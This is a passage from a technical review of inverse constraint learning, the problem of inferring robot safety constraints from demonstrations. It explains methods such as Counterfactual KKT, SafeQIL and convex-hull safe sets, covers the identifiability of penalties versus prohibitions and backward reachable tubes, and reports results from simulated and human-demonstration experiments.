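for every demonstration and every sampled alternative. Usually many answers fit. To find out which cells are certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets each cell to safe in turn and runs the solver again. If no answer remains, that cell must be unsafe. It also helps to alter only a short stretch of the demonstration. If the new trajectory differs from the old one in a single cell, the violation must be in that cell.

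The sampled alternatives add a lot of information. In an example on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, there are about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four computed demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the algorithm uses only the cells the demonstrator visited. Adding the sampled better trajectories reduces them to three. No further task on this grid could separate these three, because every shorter route through one of the doubtful cells also passes through another cell that might be unsafe.

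A constraint learned this way can concern something other than location. In another test, the researchers gave the algorithm the slope of the ground at each point of a hilly landscape. From one computer-generated path, it recovered the exact maximum slope the robot was allowed to drive on.

Chou and colleagues also prove that the algorithm can identify unsafe states only in an outer layer of the unsafe region, no thicker than the longest single step. The algorithm can establish that a particular state is unsafe only if every other state on the better trajectory is known to be safe, so the trajectory has to enter the region in one step and leave in the next. If a robot's hand moves at most two centimetres per step, the algorithm can establish only that the outer two centimetres of a stack of plates are off limits. The robot cannot reach the middle without crossing that layer, so learning the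 whole layer would be enough, but often the algorithm can't learn all of it. When the reward depends only on distance, the straight stretches of a demonstration give no information about what lies beside them, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

Cells also become impractical in more than a few dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces them with simple shapes such as boxes, so the algorithm only has to infer where the edges are. It can then classify any situation as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or undecided. These guarantees depend on having enough shapes. In a test with another U-shaped region, which takes three boxes to describe, the algorithm at first used only two and wrongly marked some safe space as unsafe. It corrected this when two boxes could no longer fit further demonstrations.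 In general, data cannot prove that there are enough boxes, because part of the constraint may lie where it affected no demonstration. The researchers chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. With random ones, the algorithm still learned the constraint but needed more demonstrations.

Both studies relied mostly on computer-generated demonstrations, but each included one test with human behaviour. In the 2018 test, the researchers recorded human steering in a driving simulator, where the task was to go around a box and then between some trees. People are rarely optimal, so a path slightly better than theirs may be safe. The researchers therefore treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was more than 10% lower than that of the human path, and gave smaller improvements a lower probability of being unsafe. The error in the learned map was larger than in any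 of their other experiments.

In the 2019 test, a person used virtual reality to move a robot arm with seven joints. The researchers had limited the position and tilt of its hand, as if it had to keep a cup upright. Chou and colleagues again counted a path as a violation only if it was at least 10% better than the person's. After the first few of the five demonstrations, the algorithm had ruled out too many angles, but the fifth largely corrected this. The remaining errors were larger than with seven computer-generated demonstrations, from which the algorithm recovered the limits almost exactly. The 10% margin is a guess about how close people come to the best path. If someone clumsily takes a path 20% longer than necessary, the algorithm will label safe shortcuts as forbidden.

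### Conditions that an optimal demonstration satisfies

Sampling whole trajectories requires equations for how the system moves, or at least a simulator. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Counterfactual KKT, a method that learns how the system moves from the demonstrations. KKT refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally satisfies.

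If a driver earns two points for each extra km/h but always drives at exactly 100, something must be stopping her from going faster. If her reward is instead highest at 80 and she drives at 80, we can infer only that any speed limit is at least 80, because she would choose that speed even without a limit.

The KKT conditions make this reasoning precise. Let $g(s,a)$ be the unknown constraint, which is positive when a combination of state and action is forbidden, and let $f$ describe the dynamics, so that $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. Define

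$$L=\sum_t\Big[-r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_t\,g(s_t,a_t)+\nu_t^{\top}\big(s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

At every step of an optimal demonstration,

$$g(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,g(s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \nabla_{s,a}L=0.$$

The first condition is that the demonstrator obeys the constraint. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ is the rate at which the achievable reward would increase if the constraint were loosened slightly at step $t$, and it can't be negative. The third condition allows it to be above zero only when the demonstrator is at the boundary, where $g=0$. The last condition is that the constraint and the laws of motion exactly offset any gain in reward from a small change to the trajectory, so no such change would help. The multiplier $\nu_t$ plays the same role for the laws of motion as $\lambda_t$ does for the constraint.

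For the driver, let $g=v-\theta$, where $v$ is her speed and $\theta$ is the unknown limit. The last condition gives $-2+\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=2$. Since $\lambda$ is above zero, $g$ must be zero, and the limit is 100. For the driver whose reward peaks at 80, an extra km/h adds no reward, so $\lambda=0$ and the conditions only require that $\theta\ge 80$. These inferences depend on having the right reward function. If the first driver stays at 100 to save fuel and the reward function leaves out fuel, the algorithm will infer a speed limit that doesn't exist.

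When researchers know the form of the constraint except for one number, a solver can search for the value at which the demonstration comes closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems with one computer-generated demonstration each. For a quadcopter, the solver found the exact size of an obstacle. For the cheetah-like robot, it placed a boundary at −2.98 when the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, it found −2.05, which is too strict. That robot's demonstration also satisfied these conditions less well.

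### Generating violations instead of recording them

Usually nobody knows the form of the constraint, so a neural network has to represent it. The KKT conditions then aren't enough, because the algorithm can only check them along the demonstrations, and every demonstration is safe. The network also needs examples of what is forbidden. The main earlier method that works from fixed recordings, ICSDICE, gets these from a second set of recordings that may include violations. Collecting that set on a real robot could be dangerous.

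Counterfactual KKT generates the examples by taking 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, altering the actions at random, and using the learned dynamics to predict where they would lead. It then adds the predicted reward over those steps to an estimate of the reward the demonstrator would typically collect from the final state onward. If the total is higher than the original's, the algorithm trains the network to treat the altered sequence as forbidden. Without the estimate of later reward, turning into a dead end could look like a better route because the first 24 steps were fast.

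Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, every sequence that passes this test contains a violation, because otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it and done better. The predictions are not exact in practice, so the researchers checked the selected sequences against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the sequences contained a violation.

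They then compared the method with ICSDICE, using only programs as demonstrators. In four two-dimensional mazes, they divided the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. For every method, the researchers counted the most suspicious 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the score tests where a method places the unsafe region but not whether it gets the size right. When a planner used the learned maps to find routes, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in unsafe areas with Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

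On the five robots, they counted the steps that violated the true constraint in runs of up to 1,000 steps.

| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping robot, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah-like robot, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walking robot, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

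The reductions range from 35% to 97%. Two of the robots also earned more reward than with ICSDICE, while the other three earned less. Violations varied widely between training runs. In the first row, the mean was 87.5 and the standard deviation across ten runs was 117. The walking robot still broke its speed limit in 74 steps per run, which would be a poor result for a constraint meant to be hard.

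The experiment also does not show that an agent can learn safe behaviour from safe recordings alone. The researchers learned the constraint only from safe demonstrations, but they then used it to filter another 200,000 recorded transitions, which could include violations, and trained the final policies on the filtered data. They did this to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair.

Both parts of the method were necessary. A network that learned only from the generated violations rejected all of those additional transitions. The resulting cheetah-like and walking robots committed no violations but earned slightly less than zero reward. A network that learned only from the KKT conditions was too permissive on four of the five robots. As with the waiter's slow route, evidence about what is forbidden has to be balanced against something that keeps the constraint from covering too much. The researchers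 also had to simplify the KKT conditions by treating each step separately, because training with the full version was unstable.

The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward function with a neural network that had learned to predict it, violations rose on all five robots. In the joint-speed task they rose from 15 to 89 per run, slightly more than with ICSDICE. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, which is how much it changes with a small change in behaviour, and a network can predict rewards well while getting the slopes wrong. Training the network to match the true slopes reduced the violations, but that requires the true reward function, which nobody has for a person in a kitchen.

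### Staying near what people did

An agent can also learn from demonstrations without working out the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, from February 2026, introduces an algorithm for this called SafeQIL. While the agent explores, a classifier estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent learns from the ordinary reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty, and the algorithm caps the estimated future reward at the estimate for a matching demonstrated state. This gives the agent an incentive to return to the demonstrated path without preventing it from leaving.

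All the demonstrations in this study came from people, who used a keyboard to control 40 runs of each of four simulated tasks. The tasks involved steering small robots around hazards, pressing buttons and pushing objects. The recorded runs had a safety cost of zero. Compared with an agent that had no safety training, SafeQIL reduced this cost by 30% on the task of reaching goals among obstacles and by 76% to 92% on the other three. However, its average reward on the button and pushing tasks was slightly below zero, while the people scored 14.1 and 7.5.

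Anwar and colleagues' method did worse. The researchers tried two settings on the goal-reaching task, where the agent without safety training had a cost of 49. One setting had a cost of 63, and the other had a cost of 43 but earned almost no reward. Methods came close to the people only on the simplest task, which required staying inside a boundary. There, a variational relative of Anwar and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than the people did, at a cost of 5.5. These results are much weaker than those Anwar and colleagues obtained with simulated demonstrators, but the tasks also differed, so the human demonstrations may not be the reason.

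## Why different rules explain the same behaviour

More demonstrations do not always help an algorithm find the right rule, because two rules can predict the same behaviour. For example, a woman walks through a park every morning and always takes the three-minute path around the lawn, although crossing it would take one minute. The park may forbid walking on the grass, or she may be allowed to cross but prefer two extra minutes of walking to wet shoes. Watching her for a thousand more mornings would not show which explanation is right, because both predict that she takes the path every time.

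An explanation is *identifiable* if the data could in principle single it out, which is possible only if every rival predicts different data. Let $p$ be the share of mornings on which she crosses the lawn, and let her reward be minus the number of minutes she walks. Her average reward is then $-3+2p$. If a rule requires $p\le 0$, her best choice is $p=0$. If there is no rule, but wet shoes bother her as much as $w$ minutes of walking, she maximises $-3+(2-w)p$, and her best choice is again $p=0$ whenever $w$ is more than 2. Her behaviour therefore can't identify which explanation is right.

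Her dislike $w$ plays the same part as the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in a constrained Markov decision process. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. Under mild conditions, there is a penalty $\lambda^*$ for which these two problems have the same solution:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_c(\pi)\le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda^* J_c(\pi).$$

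One of the conditions is that the agent also earns a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, which guarantees a single best policy. Without the bonus, policies that exceed the limit can tie for best under the penalty, such as the kitchen robot taking the fast route every time.

As with the two routes through the kitchen, the explanations predict different behaviour when the task changes. Suppose repairs lengthen the path so that going around takes ten minutes. A prohibition would still keep her off the grass, but if she would walk only five extra minutes to keep her shoes dry, she would cross, because crossing now saves nine. In a dry August, a prohibition would still keep her off the grass, but a dislike of wet shoes would not. Neither change is a perfect test. If she goes around during the repairs, she may be willing to walk more than nine extra minutes to keep her shoes dry, and if she goes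 around in August, she may also dislike pollen. A strong enough dislike predicts the same behaviour as a prohibition, however much time crossing would save. A robot that learned from her recorded walks needs the right explanation only when its task differs from hers, but those walks don't show which explanation is right.

### Learning the reward when the rule is known

In inverse constraint learning, the algorithm is usually given the reward and infers the rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the opposite case, in which it is given the rule and infers the reward. Their smallest example has two actions, which we can picture as taking the path, which scores 0 points, and crossing the lawn, which scores 2. A formula that includes the bonus for randomness determines the demonstrator's choices, so it doesn't always choose the lawn. Without a rule, it would cross the lawn on 88% of mornings,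 but a rule limits it to 75%, so it crosses on exactly 75%.

An observer who doesn't know about the rule would conclude that the lawn is worth only 1.1 points more than the path, because an unrestricted walker with that difference would cross on 75% of mornings. This estimate is too low by 0.9 points, which is the multiplier. An observer who knows the rule avoids this mistake, but can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because a walker who valued the lawn at 5 or 50 points would also cross on 75% of mornings.

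For demonstrators of this kind, the rewards that fit the behaviour are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\kappa\log\pi_E(a\mid s)\;+\;\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s')\big]\;+\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus for randomness and $s'$ is the next state. The first term comes from the observed behaviour. The last term adds any multiple of the cost $c_i$ of each constraint whose limit the demonstrator has reached, which is why the lawn could be worth 50.

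The middle term, called *potential shaping*, can use any function $\eta$ of the state. For example, it could give the walker five points for stepping onto the grass and take them back, with an adjustment for discounting, when she steps off. These points cancel out over any walk, so they don't change which route is best, but only as long as each step leads where it used to. If the park puts up a fence, a step towards the grass leaves the walker on the path, and a robot with this reward could collect five points every time it bumped into the fence.

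The last term causes errors when the limits change. If the park lifts its rule, a robot that learned a difference of 1.1 points will still cross on 75% of mornings, while the demonstrator would cross on 88%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under every limit and every small change in the dynamics only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. Adding the same constant for every state and action doesn't change the behaviour, because every policy gains equally. But behaviour from a single setting never determines the reward this closely if the algorithm has to consider every possible reward function.

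It can do so if the designer rules out enough reward functions in advance that no difference between two of the remaining ones could come from potential shaping or from the costs. Checking this requires knowing the constraints and how actions change the state.

The test of the theory used a grid of 36 cells and a computed demonstrator that could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The algorithms received the demonstrator's exact policy, so a shortage of data can't explain any errors. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best possible score, which includes the bonus for randomness.

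| What the algorithm assumed | Limits in place | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits, rewards only in the 20 edge cells | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Known limits, rewards in any cell | 0.0000 | 0.0017 |
| No limits, rewards only in the 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limits, rewards in any cell | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the same problem as the lawn. Because the algorithm could assign rewards anywhere, it could imitate the limits by giving the restricted cells low rewards. It came close to the demonstrator while the limits applied, but did worst of all once they were removed.

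### Is a separate constraint necessary?

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that if a penalty can reproduce the effect of a constraint, it may be simpler to learn only the penalty. Inverse constraint learning normally nests searches for the cost function $c$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy. The cost function and multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the permitted cost functions include every positive multiple of each member, the search over $c$ already covers every value of $\lambda c$, and the search for $\lambda$ is redundant. Without it, the method is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the algorithm learns a correction to a known reward instead of a whole reward.

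This requires costs that can grow without limit, so it rules out networks like Anwar and colleagues', whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues instead let the cost grow and add a term that keeps it small on the demonstrations. Their simpler method did as well as or better than earlier ones on benchmark tasks with simulated robots.

A follow-up from the same group, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to a small robot car that should stay in the right-hand lane. The demonstrator was a scripted controller that knew the exact position of the car and the lanes, and the known reward was speed. In simulation, the learned correction nearly doubled the time the car spent in its lane on a large loop, compared with training on speed alone. A car trained on a hand-written reward left the lane less often, but it barely moved. The policy also drove a physical robot around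 a small track a few times.

All of these tests used a learned penalty in the task it came from or one much like it. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches when the task changes. They first confirm that the penalty takes fewer samples to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for a separate constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. The extra samples are used to estimate whether each action would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's choice, because only actions that would have earned more need a cost. Since this compares upper bounds, the real difference could be much smaller.

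The penalty loses its advantage when it is transferred to a new task. It only has to be large enough to outweigh the temptation in the original task, so a bigger temptation in the new one can outweigh it, just as the repairs to the path outweighed the five-minute dislike. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint does not have this weakness wherever the forbidden regions of the old and new tasks overlap. The guarantee does not hold for a soft constraint, which lets an agent visit any state if it does so rarely enough, but they argue that a cost function still handles changes in reward better than a penalty does.

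The experiments used four small grids with computed demonstrators. In the original grids, where reaching the goal earned 1 point, agents with a learned penalty and agents with a separate constraint both learned to avoid the forbidden cells, though those with the penalty learned faster. In the new grids, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 points, and random moves were twice as common. There, the agents with the learned penalty entered forbidden cells, while those with a separate constraint learned to avoid them.

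This result was almost inevitable. A penalty just large enough to deter an agent from a 1-point goal is unlikely to deter it from a 15-point one. Because the true rule was a prohibition, the penalty could not have been the better explanation.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems. A constraint transfers better because the agent keeps the cost function and finds a new multiplier for each task. A designer could in principle do the same with a cost learned by Hugessen and colleagues' method, by requiring the expected cost to be zero in the new task. This would work if the learned cost were zero for everything safe and positive for everything forbidden. The designer would choose between a penalty and a prohibition after learning the cost, without help from the demonstrations.

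### What a known reward assumes

Liu and colleagues explain that algorithms usually take the reward as given because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. For the walker in the park, this assumption removes the ambiguity. If her reward is simply minus the number of minutes her walk takes, wet shoes can't matter to her, so the lawn must be off limits.

But if she does mind wet shoes, the algorithm will infer a rule from her dislike, as it would from the waiter's liking for the view. The assumption is reasonable for a program whose reward the researchers wrote, but for a person it requires a complete list of everything she cares about apart from the rule.

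Some ambiguity remains even when the reward is correct. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, the data don't favour either one. In such cases, the likelihood method forbids too much unless something limits it.

### Several tasks under one rule

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks to keep the learned constraint from forbidding too much. A visitor who walks to the café may pass the lawn on the left, which leaves open whether the path on the right is forbidden. Another visitor takes that path to the boathouse, so it must be allowed. Neither crosses the lawn, although it would save both of them time. Demonstrations of more tasks therefore remove places from the constraint when someone has a reason to go there, and add evidence for it where everyone gives up a shortcut.

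They describe the learning as a game. One player for each task looks for the policy $\pi^i$ that earns the most reward under the current constraint. A constraint player then looks for the cost function that these policies incur most and the demonstrators least. With $K$ tasks, and $\pi_E^i$ for the demonstrator's policy in task $i$, the game is

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r^i}(\pi_E^i)-J_{r^i}(\pi^i)+\lambda^i\big(J_c(\pi^i)-J_c(\pi_E^i)\big)\Big].$$

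All tasks share the cost $c$, but each has its own reward $r^i$ and its own multiplier $\lambda^i$. The multiplier can therefore be larger in a task where a shortcut earns more reward, even though the rule is the same.

The cost function $c$ is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action. Kim and colleagues show that determining it exactly takes as many demonstrators as there are numbers, which would be 144 for a grid of 36 cells with four actions. Each demonstrator must behave optimally for a different task, be exactly at the limit, and not be a mixture of the others. Each must also take every action in every state at least occasionally, which nobody who obeys a hard constraint would do.

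They therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are a large enough random sample from some population, an agent with the learned constraint will be about as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks from the same population. This holds on average over tasks, so the agent may still be unsafe on an unusual one.

Their demonstrators were all programs. From a single task with a simulated four-legged robot, the algorithm recovered a speed limit of 0.75 and a boundary on the robot's position. This was possible because the algorithm considered only linear functions of the relevant quantity, so the form of the rule was fixed in advance. When the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact rule, but the learned policy was as safe as the demonstrator and got more reward.

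In a harder test, the robot had ten tasks, each with a different goal to reach in a maze. It could walk through the walls but was penalised for doing so. A network trained on one task placed false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, as did taking the highest output for each cell. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

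The method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the same constraint, but a shared dislike could produce the same behaviour. Observing more tasks can reveal the dislike only if the disliked shortcut is sometimes valuable enough that somebody takes it.

### Mixing demonstrated behaviour

Nobody knows each driver's or pedestrian's reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, first show that learning a shared penalty may be impossible even with known rewards. For example, suppose two walkers in the park may each cross the lawn on at most half of all mornings, and crossing is worth 2 points to one and 4 to the other. Both will cross on exactly half. A penalty can explain this only if it makes each walker indifferent between the lawn and the path. It would have to be 2 for the first walker and 4 for the second, so no single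 penalty can explain both walkers' behaviour. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each task its own multiplier, but they need to know the rewards.

Lindner and colleagues do without rewards by relying on the fact that, when a limit applies to average cost, any mix of permitted behaviours is also permitted. If one permitted walker crosses on 20% of mornings and another on 60%, someone who copies the first on some days and the second on others also stays within the limit. Any rate between 20% and 60% is therefore safe, whatever the two walkers wanted. A rate of 70% might also be safe, but the data don't show that it is, so the algorithm doesn't allow it.

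With more than one quantity to track, the algorithm describes each demonstrator $i$ by a list $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$ of discounted totals, such as time spent speeding or too close to another car. The safe set is the *convex hull* of these lists, meaning all their weighted averages:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1 .$$

Every policy in this set is safe if all the demonstrators were safe and each true cost is a weighted sum of the listed quantities. The demonstrators don't have to be optimal. The set can't be made larger without further assumptions, because any policy outside it would violate some constraint that fits all the demonstrations.

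In grids of 100 cells with computed demonstrators, this method produced safe policies in all 100 repetitions, even when the goals or the dynamics changed. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all produced unsafe policies, although one of them was given the rewards. In a driving simulator, the demonstrators were cars that a program had optimised for different routes and driving styles. The algorithm learned from left and right turns at a crossing and then had to drive straight on. It stayed within the limits and, with about 200 demonstrations, also earned a high reward. The penalty-based methods mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

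Some of this safety came from the car standing still before the crossing when the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set. Standing still counted as safe but earned no reward. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour can't do well on a truly new task. They are right if the list records every state and action, because then only mixtures of the demonstrations count as safe. The car could drive straight on because its list was a much coarser summary, but this makes safety depend on which quantities someone chooses to list. If the list leaves out the distance to cyclists, a policy can match the demonstrators on every listed quantity and still pass cyclists too closely.

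### Demonstrators who want different things

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that tries to learn both the shared rule and what each demonstrator wants, using recordings that aren't labelled by demonstrator. The algorithm starts from a guess about the preferences of each type of demonstrator, estimates the probability that each recording came from each type, and uses those probabilities to improve the guess. It then marks unvisited states as forbidden one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, and repeats the process.

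The test used 20 simulated walks on a 25-cell grid, ten by a type of walker that likes grass and ten by one that likes rocks. Water was off limits to both. The learned constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The algorithm marked the water as off limits, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither type had any reason to enter.

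Separating the two types contributed little to this accuracy. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test 50 times and made the algorithm treat all the walks as coming from one type, the average error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. Both figures varied by more than 0.03 between repetitions. The large improvement over the older methods must therefore come from something else, perhaps from the new algorithm learning the reward instead of taking it as given. The designer also has to specify in advance how many types there are, which nobody knows for a crowd of real people.

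The algorithm has no independent way to tell a dislike from a prohibition. It learned both that the two types dislike water and that water is forbidden, so it explained the same avoidance twice. The designer sets a threshold that determines how readily the algorithm adds a prohibition. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will treat ground that the demonstrators merely disliked as forbidden, and if it is too high, the algorithm will miss real prohibitions. They cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2, so the highest usual setting requires 200 times as much evidence as the lowest to add a prohibition.

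## States where failure has happened and states where it can no longer be avoided

Even when we are certain that a demonstrator is obeying a prohibition, her behaviour may not show which states it covers. Suppose two cars are driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, and each is 30 m away from it. One has strong brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, and the other has weak brakes that slow it by 4 m/s every second. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops, so the strong car needs 25 m and can stop with 5 m to spare. The weak car needs 50 m, so although it hasn't touched anything yet, it will hit the wall at about 13 m/s even if its driver brakes fully now.

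Control engineers have a term for each kind of danger. The *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means that the car has reached the wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. If $d$ is the distance to the wall,

$$\mathcal{F}=\{(d,v): d\le 0\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})=\Big\{(d,v): d\le \frac{v^2}{2a}\Big\}.$$

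Both cars have the same failure set, but each car's tube depends on its brakes. The tube always contains the failure set, since a car that has already hit the wall can no longer avoid hitting it.

To compute a tube, engineers work out how close the system would come to failure under the best possible control, with disturbances such as wind always pushing it toward failure. For a braking car without disturbances, this is $d-v^2/2a$, the gap that remains when the car stops. From 30 m, the gap is 5 m for the car with strong brakes and −20 m for the one with weak brakes. The tube consists of the states where the gap is zero or less. The calculation starts from the failure set, so somebody has to specify where the wall is.

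### Why demonstrations fit both

Inverse constraint learning is meant to identify the states where failure has happened, such as hitting a wall, without anyone specifying them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an ideal algorithm instead finds the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

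The argument begins with a lemma about two drivers with the same goal. One must stay out of the failure set. The other must stay out of the whole tube, which consists of the failure set and the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. A policy that never enters the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The converse also holds, because a policy that entered the tube would eventually fail. Both rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, so the best policy is the same under both.

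This holds for any reward. In the park, a longer detour could reveal whether the walker was obeying a rule or avoiding wet shoes, but no change of task can distinguish the wall from the tube as long as the car stays the same.

The proof assumes that a car in the tube is certain to crash, whereas the definition requires only that it might. Suppose invisible ice sometimes cuts the strong car's deceleration to 4 m/s². The tube then extends to 50 m, because the driver can't be sure of stopping in less. If she refuses to take any risk, she stays out of the tube and the lemma still holds. But if she risks waiting until 40 m to brake and there is no ice, she stops safely, and the recording of a safe drive includes a state from inside the tube.

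The main theorem describes what an ideal algorithm learns in a single round:

1. The algorithm starts with no constraint and trains an agent to maximise the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Since nothing is off limits, the bonus gives every state some probability, including crashes.
2. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states that the agent visits from those that the demonstrator visits. If $\rho(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, the best possible classifier has the output

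$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}.$$

3. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so there the denominator is zero and the output is infinite. The theorem assumes that she visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, which makes the output finite there.

The states with infinite output are the ones the algorithm treats as forbidden, and they are exactly the tube.

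### Safe states that nobody visits

The assumption in the last step is strong. The classifier's output is infinite for every state that the agent visits and the demonstrator doesn't, whether or not the state is dangerous. To show that the strong car's tube ends at 25 m, somebody has to drive at 20 m/s to just outside that distance and then brake as hard as possible. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², will start braking 100 m from the wall. The classifier would then treat every shorter distance at that speed as forbidden, although the car can still stop from 25 m. The region learned from careful human drivers is therefore likely to be larger than the tube.

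The known reward explained why the waiter avoided the slow route, but it can't help here because the proof doesn't use it. The random agent goes everywhere, so only the demonstrator's visits can show that a state is safe.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstrator is unlikely to visit every safe state. They address this by combining several tasks, as in Kim and colleagues' game, and counting a state as safe if any demonstrator visits it in any task. The theorem still applies if all the tasks have the same states, dynamics and constraint.

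A designer can also choose tasks that bring demonstrators close to the danger. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal points for which the shortest permitted path is likely to run right along the edge of the forbidden region. The points must also be safe with at least a chosen probability, given what the algorithm has learned so far. This should locate the boundary with fewer demonstrations if the demonstrator wants the shortest path and is willing to go close to the edge, but people often leave a margin.

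### A simulated car with strong or weak controls

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. By default, the car moves forward at a speed of 0.6. In the strong version, the controls can add or subtract up to 1.5 and turn the car at a rate of up to 1.5. In the weak version, both limits are 0.7. A disturbance can also push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The strong car can back away from the obstacle at 0.9, but the weak one can do so at only 0.1, so it has to start turning early.

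The demonstrators were all programs that the researchers trained with full knowledge of where the obstacle was. They supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned one constraint for the strong car and another for the weak car, and the researchers separately computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. In plots, each learned region looked similar to the true tube for that car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations didn't cover. They stopped at about 200 tasks because the algorithm has to train an agent for each one.

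They also scored the learned regions for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, averaged over three training runs. These scores are hard to interpret because, according to the caption, they compare the learned regions with the failure set, while the text cites them as evidence about the tube. If the caption is right, a high score for the weak car would count against the theory, since that car's tube is much larger than the obstacle. The experimental evidence is therefore mainly the resemblance in the plots for one simple system, though the lemma doesn't depend on the experiments.

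### What the limit includes besides the wall

For the car used in the demonstrations, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A warning system based only on the failure set would go off on impact, whereas one based on the tube can go off while the car can still stop. Qadri and colleagues also suggest inverse constraint learning as a new way to compute tubes when nobody has specified the failure set.

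The disadvantage is that the learned limit depends on what the car can do as well as where the wall is. The paper compares this to the difference between a reward function and a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. A value function makes it easier to choose an action, but it is harder to reuse elsewhere because it depends on what the agent can do.

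When the demonstrator is a person, the limit also depends on her reaction time. If the wall comes into view only as the car rounds a bend, a driver who takes one second to react will travel 20 m before she brakes, so she needs 45 m to stop even in the strong car. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second needs 27 m. If she slows down before bends to allow for her reaction time, an algorithm that learns from her will make the same allowance for the computer, even though the computer reacts faster.

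In a kitchen, someone with quick hands can leave a plate near the edge of the counter because she can catch it if it slips. Recordings of her show the position as safe, which it is for her, but a slower robot would not catch the plate in time. She also keeps her fingers off hot pans, which would not hurt a steel gripper, so here even the failure set differs between the person and the robot.

### Using one car's limit in another

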